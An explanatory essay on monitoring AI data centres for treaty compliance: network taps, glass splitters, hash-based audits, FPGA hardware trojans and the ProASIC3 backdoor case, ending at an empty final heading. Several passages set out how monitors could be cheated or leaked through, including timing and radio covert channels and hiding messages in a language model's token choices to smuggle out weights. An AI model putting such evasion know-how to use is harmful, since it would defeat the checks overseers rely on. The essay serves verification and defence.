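# Can FPGAs and network taps be trusted by both sides of an AI agreement?

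## What a compliance monitor does and what each side must trust

AI verification means checking whether a state or company keeps to agreed rules about artificial intelligence, without taking its word for it. The rules might cap the size of a training run, require safety tests before a model goes into use, or forbid particular uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements of this kind and finds that they overlap a good deal and rely largely on controlling the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects.

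The literature borrows the terms *prover* and *verifier* from computer security. The prover is the party whose data centre comes under the agreement and who wants to show compliance without giving away secrets. The verifier checks that compliance. In a treaty between two states, each may have to be both, so a government that demands intrusive checks abroad has to accept them at home. The *monitor* is the device, or set of devices, that records evidence of what the prover's computers did and passes it to the verifier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a monitor that uses parts already on the market, including passive splitters (pieces of glass that divide the light in an optical fibre into two copies) and field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs (chips whose logic circuit the user sets after manufacture).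 Whether two rivals could both trust a monitor made of such parts is an open question.

The rivals may be very capable. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. In its scenario, the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the hardest violation to catch is the use of a permitted model for forbidden work. The verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

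Even a perfect monitor would solve only part of the verification problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits that problem into four questions: whether declared work ran as claimed, whether it obeys the rules, whether known data centres did anything undeclared, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. A monitor gives evidence that the declared work ran and that a known data centre did nothing else. It does not help find hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding them as a separate problem, and expect it to become unmanageable first as violations require fewer chips.

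### From a copied packet to an audit

Take one question that a customer types into a chatbot. It reaches the data centre in encrypted form, and a gateway at the edge decrypts it and passes it on to the servers. Cankaya and colleagues put their monitor directly behind this gateway, where all traffic between the servers and the outside world has to pass. A *network tap*, meaning a device that copies the traffic on a link, duplicates the question on its way in and the answer on its way out, along with everything else on the wire. (If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the monitor records the encrypted form and the prover keeps the keys for later.)

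The monitor then computes a *hash* of each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Nobody can recover the data from it or feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. Releasing a hash therefore commits a party to one exact version of the data, and the party can later prove that the data it shows is that version. In Cankaya's working paper, the tap reads the outer structure of the packets but not their content, so one hash may cover the end of one answer and the start of the next. Reading only the structure keeps the device simple and leaves an attacker little to exploit.

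The monitor sends the hashes to the verifier over a dedicated fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover an identical copy, and the prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that nothing else was sent. The monitor sends no timestamps, because nobody can check the last digits of a very precise timestamp, and a dishonest monitor could use them as a *covert channel*, a hidden way of passing information through something meant to carry only agreed data. Instead, both parties record when each hash arrives.

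The prover keeps the originals for as long as the agreement requires, because a hash proves nothing without its original. It also keeps a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which piece of work.

Weeks or years later, the verifier picks a few hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching originals into a protected facility. Computers there hash the originals again and compare the new hashes with the recorded ones. They also re-run the AI computation with the model and settings that the prover declared, and screen the work against the rules. The facility releases only a short verdict. If an original is missing or its hash does not match, the prover has failed. If the re-run gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate.

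Proposals differ on where the protected facility should be. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that the parties build and secure together. Cankaya would put it on the prover's site, so that confidential data never leaves the premises, even in encrypted form. Either way, someone has to build a computer room that both sides accept, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "a tall order".

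A monitor at the boundary is meant to catch the result of a forbidden computation on its way out of the building. It does not stop the computation from running, and it can catch the result only if guards and inspections make sure there is no other way out.

### Two demands on the same device

The verifier needs complete, unforged evidence, so the monitor must hash all the traffic and hash it correctly. The prover needs to know that nothing but the agreed hashes leaves the monitor. Nuclear arms control has terms for how each side gains this confidence. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes *authentication* as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. *Certification* is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment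 is safe and neither stores nor transmits sensitive information.

Whichever side supplies the monitor could build it to cheat the other. If the verifier builds it, an undeclared circuit could store fragments of the prover's traffic, which the monitor handles in readable form, and leak them, for instance through tiny variations in the timing of the hashes. If the prover builds it, the monitor could skip the packets of a forbidden job, or hash a harmless substitute in their place, and every later audit would pass because the substitute matches its own hash.

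Letting the other side examine the device gives only limited assurance. Vavrek and colleagues note that certification, which may give the host intrusive access to the inspector's equipment, is also a prime opportunity for the host to tamper with it. Inspection also has technical limits. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), current techniques cannot confirm that an FPGA or comparable digital chip, with its millions of transistors, contains no undeclared logic.

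The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The *root of trust* is the component that everyone assumes behaves correctly and that every other check depends on. For the claim "these hashes cover everything that left the building", the trusted computing base includes the tap, the chip that computes the hashes, and whatever controls that chip.

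A file called the *bitstream* configures an FPGA and determines which circuit it becomes. The same chip can compute hashes with one bitstream and do something else with another. Anyone relying on an FPGA therefore has to trust the blank chip, the bitstream, the software that produced the bitstream, and the mechanism that loads it.

The main alternative is built into the AI chips themselves. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's owner. The chip provides evidence through *attestation*, a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, which the verifier checks against the manufacturer's keys. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, and Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly. But a verifier that relies on attestation must also trust the manufacturer.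 Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone from the vendors' own, and prefers designs in which each side's own chips check the other's.

### Cheaters who fear exposure

No monitor can make every attack physically impossible, so most of the designs set a weaker requirement, based on an idea from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* observed that cryptographers had mostly considered two kinds of opponent: one that follows the protocol but tries to learn extra things from it, and one that will do anything at all. Security against the first is a weak guarantee, while protocols that withstand the second are very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell therefore defined a *covert adversary* in between, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, which they thought described behavior in business,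 politics and diplomacy fairly well.

The guarantee is that, under a protocol with deterrence factor ε (epsilon), the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This probability has to be relative to how often a party cheats, because a party that cheats on one occasion in a hundred can be exposed on at most one occasion in a hundred.

Cankaya turns this into a rule of thumb for treaties that the monitor deters cheating when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for exposure, exceeds the expected gain. This is easier to achieve than perfect security, but I think it is still hard, since a state can rehearse its attack in secret on a replica and try it on the real system only once it works reliably. A state that expects a decisive lead from one covert project may also consider the penalty for exposure negligible. Deterrence protects the prover less well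 than the verifier, because Aumann and Lindell's guarantee allows for cheating that succeeds even though it is detected, and a prover whose model weights have been stolen cannot recover them by proving the theft.

Random audits supply the chance of detection. Let $p$ be the share of the prover's records that are false and $k$ the number of records that the verifier checks. One random check misses the false records with probability $1-p$, and $k$ checks all miss them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

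$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a verifier making 3,200 checks on a prover that has falsified 0.1% of its records. The chance that every check misses the false records is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 0.04, so the verifier finds at least one with about 96% probability. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks are enough whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. But if only 0.01% of the records are false, the verifier has just a 27% chance of finding one with 3,200 checks, and needs about 32,000 for a 96% chance.

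The arithmetic holds only under conditions that the hardware and the guards have to provide:

- The prover must commit to its records before it can know which ones the verifier will pick, and the picks must be random.
- Every record must be in the pool. Traffic that went around the monitor, or that a corrupt monitor never hashed, has no chance of selection.
- A check on a false record must always expose it. If half of the false records survive the check, the 96% drops to about 80%.
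- Honest records must always pass.

If innocent faults spoil one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks will turn up at least one mismatch 96% of the time, even when the prover has done nothing wrong. A cheater can then blame the equipment, and a verifier that treats every mismatch as a violation will wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal fault rate in advance and agreeing on steps for investigating anomalies, but the paper does not specify those steps.

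### Where monitors sit among other checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a treaty would not have to rely on one device.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Depends on suppliers that a party may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
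| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power draw show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
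| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Hard for third parties to check |

The monitors described above belong to the network-tap layer, and TEEs to the layer of chip features. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both, as well as the analog sensors, until research makes substantial progress; the layers that rely on people need less preparation. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development, while Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused effort.

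The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November they agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Small pilots of the hardware exist. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* by Amodo, an engineering firm, Amodo is building a system of network taps and re-computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, and the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, which plays the attacker, controls the test plan for Lucid's testbed and publishes both failures and successes.

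## What a passive optical tap can and cannot be trusted to do

The monitor records hashes of a copy of the traffic, so both sides have to accept the device that makes the copy before they can accept anything else. On an optical fibre, that device can be a glass splitter. In Cankaya's working paper, both sides need to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures around the equipment. Each party in the paper distrusts any chip it did not make at home, even after an inspection.

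### Glass that divides light

The simplest splitter is a pair of optical fibres heated and drawn out until their cores almost touch. Light leaks from one core into the other along the fused section, and the geometry of that section determines how much crosses. Another type is a small glass chip with etched channels that guide and divide the light. Neither contains transistors, firmware or updatable logic, as Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

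A fused-glass splitter also cannot store or carry out instructions, so it cannot pass every test and then change its behaviour months later when a particular input arrives, as a sabotaged chip can. Inspectors can measure how it divides the light, examine the joint under a microscope, and check that the housing contains nothing else. The working paper also proposes making splitters easy to swap, so that inspectors can remove one without warning and cut it open in a laboratory.

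An *optical isolator* lets light through in only one direction. It usually consists of a crystal inside a magnet, between two polarising filters set at 45 degrees to each other. The crystal rotates the polarisation of forward-travelling light by 45 degrees, which aligns it with the second filter. Light coming back is rotated another 45 degrees in the same direction, so its polarisation is at right angles to the first filter and it is blocked. Engineers mostly use isolators to keep reflections out of lasers, but they can also serve as *data diodes*, links that carry data only one way.

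An isolator blocks light only around its design wavelength, so Cankaya adds other precautions. The sending end has no detector, the receiving end has no laser, and splitters on either side of the isolator let the prover watch for light going the wrong way. The verifier's audit requests would enter the protected facility through a link like this. One-way taps are already on sale. Profitap's *High Density Modular TAP* lists a "DiodeTAP" module for speeds up to 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

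### How much light there is to share

A splitter creates no light, so whatever the monitor receives, the main link loses. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). If a branch receives a fraction $f$ of the light, its loss is

$$L = -10\log_{10} f$$

Losses in decibels add up along a link, which makes it easy to work out a budget.

| Split (main link / monitor) | Loss on the main link | Loss on the monitoring branch |
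|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.5 dB | 5.2 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.5 dB | 10.0 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.2 dB | 13.0 dB |

Real splitters lose a little more light than ideal ones. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allows up to 0.2 dB for imperfections and 0.1 dB for splicing the splitter into the fibre. The product page *PacketRaven Network TAP*, from the vendor NEOX Networks, gives typical losses for a 70/30 split of about 2 dB on the 70% output and 6 dB on the 30% output.

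Fast links, unlike slow ones, have little light to spare. One common standard for 400 Gb/s links of up to 500 metres allows about 3 dB of loss between transmitter and receiver. A typical cable run with four connectors uses 1.4 dB of that, which leaves about 1.6 dB. An even split would lose more than that and break the link. A 90/10 splitter loses nearly 0.8 dB, including its imperfections, so the link should still work, with about 0.8 dB left.

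The monitoring branch may then get too little light. The lasers on such a link send one to two milliwatts down each fibre, and a 90/10 splitter passes a tenth of that, 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, to the monitor. A receiver demonstrated in 2024 needs about 0.11 milliwatts at this speed, so whether it can read the copy depends on how bright the laser is. More sensitive detectors already in production need only about 0.06 milliwatts. For the next generation of links, which signal twice as fast, the best ordinary receiver that Cankaya found needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so the monitor would have to amplify the light first.

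Data that Meta published on its own links show that received light varies widely, with some links far dimmer than the rest, and Cankaya concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss on the main link would measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet. Cisco, which makes network equipment, also warns that faster optical modules have tighter signal margins and suffer more from dust, heat and mechanical stress. A training job that spans thousands of chips can stall when one link briefly drops out. Cankaya therefore prefers a 95/5 split where it is feasible, although this halves the light for the monitor again.

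Many short links inside data centres use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. The research note finds a passive tap feasible on these links only with a 95/5 split and without the usual patch panels, so operators would probably have to replace the optical modules at both ends. Amodo is investigating how well passive splitting works on the fastest links under realistic conditions, which is still unknown. These limits don't affect the monitor's own links to the verifier, because those links carry only hashes and their designers can allow for a splitter from the start.

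### Where the simplicity stops

A receiver still has to turn the copied light into bits. Fast links use four levels of brightness, so that each pulse carries two bits, and send more than 50 billion pulses a second. At that rate the pulses blur into one another, and a digital signal processor in the receiver has to undo the blurring and decide which level each pulse had. Reading the tap's copy therefore depends on a kind of chip that is hard to inspect. Each side can read its own copy with its own receiver, so neither has to trust the other's. But if the prover had sabotaged the verifier's receiver, it could make the monitor hash something other than what crossed the fibre. Cankaya expects that securing the supply chain of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country has to trust them.

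Some newer optical modules leave this processor out and rely on the chip they plug into to drive the link, so the trust problem moves to that chip. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* reports that the first such modules consume 5 to 8 watts, compared with well over 10 for conventional ones.

A splitter also passes on any message that a sender hides in the light's polarisation or wavelength, and a receiver that measures only brightness will miss it. Receiving the signal and sending it out again with a fresh laser removes such messages. Re-sending the packets on a fixed schedule removes messages hidden in their timing. Both methods need an *active tap*, which sits in the path of the traffic and contains electronics.

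A passive tap cannot split the signal in a copper cable. Inside a rack, AI chips mostly exchange data over copper cables a few metres long, and a tap there has to receive the electrical signal, repair it and send it on. Cankaya describes two ways to do this, a modified switch chip or an extra signal-repair chip in the cable path. Either would need a vendor's cooperation and at least a year of work before manufacturing. The repair chip would also add 60 billionths of a second or more at each hop. Passive taps are missing more traffic as manufacturers put more chips into each copper-connected rack. Cankaya thinks one of NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU racks could train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026 without sending any of the internal traffic over fibre.

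If the operator encrypts the traffic, the tap records ciphertext, and the prover has to produce the keys at an audit. According to the research note, data at the building's boundary should in many cases be readable without the keys, because providers often decrypt customers' traffic at sites closer to the customers. Trusted execution environments, the main alternative to an external monitor, are a harder case because they hide the keys even from the operator. Once a session has ended, the prover and the manufacturer may both be unable to recover them. The parties would then have to leave the tapped links unencrypted or put an active device in the middle. In April 2026 this problem mainly affected NVIDIA's newer systems. Google, Amazon and AMD did not encrypt the links between their AI chips.

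A tap cannot capture data that travels by another path, and according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Radio leakage is harder for guards to spot than an undeclared cable, but it is slow. The fastest such channel in the research note reached about 1,000 bits per second at three metres in a laboratory. Moving even 0.1% of the output of a 100,000-GPU data centre would take 1.6 to 3.2 million bits per second, so Cankaya considers the risk negligible if the operators add jamming and noise. Cankaya calls the 0.1% threshold somewhat arbitrary. Even at 1,000 bits per second, a page of text takes less than half a minute to send, and the useful result of a forbidden computation may be no longer than a page.

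The biggest gap is in the traffic that the tap copies perfectly. Language models choose their words partly at random, which gives a dishonest operator room to hide a message in the choice. Re-running the computation at an audit removes most of this freedom, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) remain. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

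$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second,}$$

enough to carry out a model of one terabyte in under three days. The estimate is a worst case, with every chip busy and the attacker in control of every answer. Making the re-run reproduce the original exactly would close the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent systems that already come close on identical hardware.

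### At the building's edge or between the chips

Network engineers call traffic in and out of a data centre *north-south* and traffic between the machines inside it *east-west*. The two differ enormously in volume. The research note works out the north-south traffic of a standard unit of 256 GPUs, which can generate about 385,000 tokens a second. A chatbot service typically sends each token in its own small packet of about 250 bytes, nearly all of it packaging, so the unit sends out

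$$385{,}000 \times 250 \times 8 \approx 0.77 \text{ Gb/s.}$$

That comes to roughly 300 Gb/s for 100,000 GPUs. Cankaya's blog post gives 400 Gb/s because it assumes about a third more tokens per GPU. One fast network card can handle either amount. The same 256 GPUs can exchange about 205,000 Gb/s of east-west traffic with other units.

The research note estimates the cost of tapping at three places. Its cost shares cover only parts, not the guards and inspections that stop anyone from bypassing the tap.

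| Place | What the tap records | Method | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's edge | Questions, answers, files and commands | Active taps hash everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Which models and datasets the chips load | Hash everything | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between AI chips | Intermediate numbers of the computation | Splitters on every fibre, random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

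The estimate for the edge has a wide safety margin. Cankaya had no data on what real AI data centres send and receive, so the estimate multiplies the chatbot traffic of a 200,000-GPU site by 100. About 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical modules at $450 each would still handle that traffic, for $885,000 in total. xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

The cheapest option is therefore also the one with electronics in the path of the traffic, so its security depends on those electronics as well as the glass. Niagara Networks, a vendor, builds active taps that keep traffic flowing when they lose power, which is what most customers want. A verifier would want the link to stop, because traffic that passes a failed monitor goes unrecorded. The prover would lose revenue while the link was down, and Cankaya estimates that a single 256-GPU unit can earn $100,000 a day.

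Recording all the traffic between chips is infeasible. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. Capturing 0.01% of a 256-GPU unit's traffic this way requires hashing about 20 Gb/s and costs around $25,000. This sample can still catch a large job. If a forbidden training run makes 30,000 transfers over the tapped links, and the monitor captures each one independently with probability 1 in 10,000, it has a 95% chance of capturing at least one.

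Unlike a tap at the edge, a tap inside the data center gives the monitor evidence of the computation itself, even if no result leaves the building. But it can miss a job whose traffic stays below the level of the tap. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips into a single pod, and an entire frontier training run could take place inside one. Supply is another limit. Installing one optical switch for every 256 chips would take about 390,000 switches for the world's expected stock of chips in 2027, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya would start with the edge, add the storage network within about a year, and spend several years on the links between chips.

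### Taps in use and the first tests

Stock exchanges already run taps on fast links. According to Cankaya's working paper, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 FPGA-based devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic, because EU market rules require timestamped evidence. About 100 US telecom service providers have installed a Subsentio probe that connects through taps or a switch's copying port and helps them comply with wiretap law.

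The research note cites the exchanges as proof that parties who distrust each other already operate such equipment. The exchanges seem to be good evidence that the equipment is fast and reliable, but weaker evidence that rivals can trust it. An exchange owns its network and chooses its own taps. Its traders may want to hide a trade, but they cannot sabotage the tap at the factory as a state might, and they do not have to let a rival's device read their secrets.

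For AI data centres, the evidence so far comes from simulations and bench tests. The software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 million bits per second, roughly 10,000 times slower than a 400 Gb/s link. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests at the full 400 Gb/s, but only of the hashing, not the tap. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 512 bytes or shorter. A specialised network processor from NVIDIA reached only 162 Gb/s because every packet had to cross its memory twice. Amodo concluded that putting a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable at sites with more than 10,000 links, and that some plans will need FPGAs or custom chips.

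Another difficulty is that the two functions that kept up at 1,500 bytes are *keyed*. They compute each fingerprint with a secret number, and they protect against forgery only while that number stays secret. Amodo sees an advantage for the verifier, since only the verifier's device could have produced a valid fingerprint. But in Cankaya's design the prover has to recompute every fingerprint to check that the monitor is leaking nothing. That requires the key, which would also let the prover forge matches. BLAKE3, the one function tested that needs no key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

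An FPGA might avoid the choice. By the research note's estimate, twelve copies of a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash without a key, could process 400 Gb/s using about 13% of a mid-range FPGA. Amodo lists an FPGA prototype as future work. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of monitor, Amodo's approach needs 17 engineering workstreams, and Amodo graded only four of them as active.

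## Whether an FPGA is harder to sabotage at the factory than a fixed chip

If ordinary servers can't hash every packet on a fast link, the monitor needs either a custom chip or an FPGA. With a custom chip, the *foundry* (the factory that manufactures chips) receives the finished layout and can study it to find the best place to add a *hardware trojan*, a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. An FPGA leaves the foundry blank, and the user loads the circuit later. This protects that circuit fairly well, but an FPGA also has parts that the user cannot change.

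### What is inside an FPGA

Most of the chip is a grid of small cells built around lookup tables. A lookup table is a tiny memory that holds the output of a logic function for every possible combination of inputs. Six inputs have $2^6 = 64$ combinations, so a table of 64 stored bits can act as any function of six bits. *Patching FPGAs* (Puschner, Ender and colleagues, 2024) describes the other main elements of a widely used family, which are flip-flops that hold single bits and programmable connections that join the cells into a larger circuit. The chip also has blocks of memory and arithmetic units. The bitstream fills in the tables and sets the connections.

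Other parts are the same in every chip of a given model, whatever the user loads. A configuration controller reads the bitstream and sets up the cells. Transceivers convert the fast electrical signals at the chip's pins into bits, and clock circuits keep everything synchronized. Many FPGAs also contain complete processor cores. In a monitor, all the copied traffic would enter through the transceivers, and the controller would determine whether the agreed circuit was running.

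### A foundry that cannot aim

The classic argument that FPGAs are harder to sabotage comes from *Trusted Design in FPGAs*, a 2007 paper by Trimberger of the FPGA maker Xilinx. Trimberger compares an FPGA to a computer and its circuit to a program. The circuit isn't loaded until after manufacture, so nobody at the factory can steal or alter it. The foundry can still tamper with the blank chip, but it has to guess where the sensitive logic will sit. The user can make sabotage less likely to succeed by placing three copies of a critical circuit in different parts of the chip and taking a majority vote of their outputs.

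Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose an FPGA has a million lookup tables, an attacker has tampered with 1,000 of them, and the critical circuit uses 100 tables placed at random. Each of the 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on a tampered table, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

With three copies, the attacker needs bad tables at the same point of the circuit in two of them. The chance of that is about $3 \times 0.001^2$ for each point, and about 0.03% that it happens at one or more of the 100 points. Both figures overstate the attacker's chance of success, because a randomly tampered table would rarely do anything useful.

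Blind sabotage is also easier to discover, which should matter a good deal to a covert adversary. The foundry doesn't know which chips will go into sensitive systems, so it has to tamper with all of them, and Trimberger notes that most go to commercial customers who may send faulty ones back for inspection. Buyers can also cut open samples and spread the expense over every product that uses the same chip model.

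Hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang argues in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, on the bunnie studios blog, that publishing a chip's design does little for trust, because users can't check that their own chip matches it without destroying the chip. Huang's team therefore chose an FPGA for Betrusted, a secure messaging device. Changing a random number in the source code moves the circuit to different cells, so sabotaging a few cells is practically useless to an attacker. Sabotage broad enough to work against any placement would enlarge the chip so much that an X-ray would show it. Huang admits that the method is "not bulletproof" and that the FPGA itself remains a closed design.

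### The parts that stay in place

Random placement and X-ray size checks do little against a small change to a part whose position the foundry knows. Trimberger conceded that an attacker might do better to attack the chip's security features, but argued that these are a very small fraction of the device, so engineers can verify them fully, and that one verification covers every design that uses the same FPGA model.

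Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*, dispute the claim that an FPGA is harder to sabotage than a fixed chip. They mainly argue that a trojan need not depend on the user's circuit. In several Xilinx families, the clock manager is a separate module, and a trojan there could count clock ticks and act after a set number, whatever the chip was doing. The FPGA's regular grid also helps an attacker find targets, because anything that breaks the pattern stands out in the layout. Tests of the security features may also miss a trojan that copies a secret key without causing a malfunction.

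They also doubt that a blind attack on the grid is harmless. An attacker could scatter many trojans that react to values in the user's logic. Each would be unlikely to fire, but they consider even a low probability of that unacceptable for critical systems. Cutting open a sample of chips can't guarantee that the intact ones are free of trojans.

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues object that triple copies use a lot of space and power, and fail if the trojan attacks the output of the voting circuit. They propose a version that needs less power. Space seems manageable for a monitor. Cankaya estimates that hashing a 400 Gb/s link takes about 13% of a mid-range FPGA, so three copies would take about 39%. A bigger limitation is that voting protects the verifier more than the prover. It can correct a wrong hash, but it doesn't stop a sabotaged cell from storing fragments of the prover's data. All three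 copies also depend on the same transceivers and configuration controller.

### A monitor's design would be public

Trimberger assumed the owner would keep the circuit secret until the chip had left the factory. A treaty monitor's circuit can't be kept secret that way because both sides have to examine the monitor's design, which would probably specify a particular FPGA model and stay in use for years. A foundry filling a later order would know which circuit the chips were for. If the order came from the treaty's inspectors, the foundry would also know which batch to tamper with, and ordinary customers would never receive the altered chips.

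Buying chips made before the parties agreed on the design would restore much of the protection. Few are needed at the building's edge, since Cankaya's generous estimate for a site with 200,000 GPUs was about 150 FPGAs. The inspectors could buy them from ordinary commercial stock, but they would have to check that nobody had relabelled newer chips as old ones. Vendors may also no longer fix weaknesses that researchers later find in the older chips.

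Huang's random placement also works with a published circuit, as long as the parties choose the placement after the chips leave the factory. They could choose a new placement for each monitor, but each one produces a new bitstream, and both sides would have to check that it still contains the agreed circuit.

Designers can give fixed chips part of the FPGA's advantage. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Baumgarten and colleagues to leave some units of a fixed chip blank during manufacture and let the user configure them afterwards. It also describes *split manufacturing*, in which a trusted foundry makes some layers of the chip and an untrusted foundry makes the rest, so the untrusted foundry never sees the whole design.

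### When the vendor and the foundry cooperate

So far the attacker has been a foundry acting alone. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat of a trojan from 0 to 10 when several parties collude. The rating is 10 if the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the integrator (who combines blocks from different suppliers) all take part. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer.

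Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous than the manufacturer because someone who knows the chip's internals can choose a trigger so rare that testers are unlikely to hit it by accident. A manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. The ratings are relative judgments about chips in general, and Rekhi and colleagues do not say how much worse an 8 is than a 6.

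An FPGA's vendor designs the blank chip, and someone else designs the circuit that runs on it. Withholding that circuit from the foundry protects against sabotage there, but the vendor still knows every detail of the controller and the transceivers. If Rekhi and colleagues are right that the vendor is more dangerous than the foundry, the classic argument for FPGAs addresses the lesser threat.

The two sides could design a custom chip together and leave the commercial vendor out, but they would have to give the foundry the complete layout. Which is less risky, a custom chip or an FPGA, depends on whether the parties worry more about the foundry or the vendor, and a government might be able to pressure both.

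### The ProASIC3 dispute

A 2012 dispute over the ProASIC3 FPGA showed how hard it is to judge a vendor's intentions from the outside. Actel designed the chip in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Military and industrial customers used it, and Actel advertised that nobody could read a loaded design back out of it.

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, found a backdoor in an FPGA. The chip's test port, which engineers use to check chips after manufacture, accepted undocumented commands, one of which required a 128-bit key. Anyone with the key could read the design and rewrite protected memory. The researchers recovered the key in about a day from small variations in the chip's power use, and estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years.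 They needed physical access to the chip. The key was the same in every chip of four product families, according to a reply from the researchers that Schneier (2012) reproduced in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*.

Microsemi, which by then owned Actel, answered that this was an internal test facility, that it disabled the facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter it on a customer's chip without the customer's passcode. Customers could also choose a setting that blocked passcode access. The company told SecurityWeek that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not shared the technical details of their equipment. The researchers replied that the passcode protected the facility only if customers set a special fuse, which the company had not told them about, and that their technique could also extract the passcode.

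Early press reports blamed a Chinese factory. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever making that claim and reports that Microsemi later confirmed the feature was its factory test interface. Whether it counts as a backdoor depends partly on the definition. Skorobogatov and Woods considered it deliberate because they found traces of it in Actel's design software. According to ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor*, Robert Graham of Errata Security said it was open to interpretation whether to call it a "security feature" or a "secret backdoor".

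For a monitor, the access the function gives matters more than whether it was put there deliberately. The function was part of the silicon, so no choice of circuit or placement would have removed it. Skorobogatov says that only a new chip design could. The need for physical access gives the verifier little reassurance, because the monitor would sit in the prover's building, protected only by seals and guards.

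The case is therefore evidence about vendors and undocumented functions, not about sabotage by a foundry. It also shows that independent researchers can find such functions, though the chip had been on the market for seven years by then.

Vendors can at least document these features and let users turn them off. Microchip, which now owns Microsemi, explains in its manual page *Factory Test Mode Access Lock* how a user can lock the factory test mode or disable it permanently. Once the mode is permanently disabled, Microchip can no longer perform failure analysis on that chip. In a treaty, this would make it harder to find out whether a monitor had failed by accident or somebody had tampered with it.

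### What the US military requires of its own FPGAs

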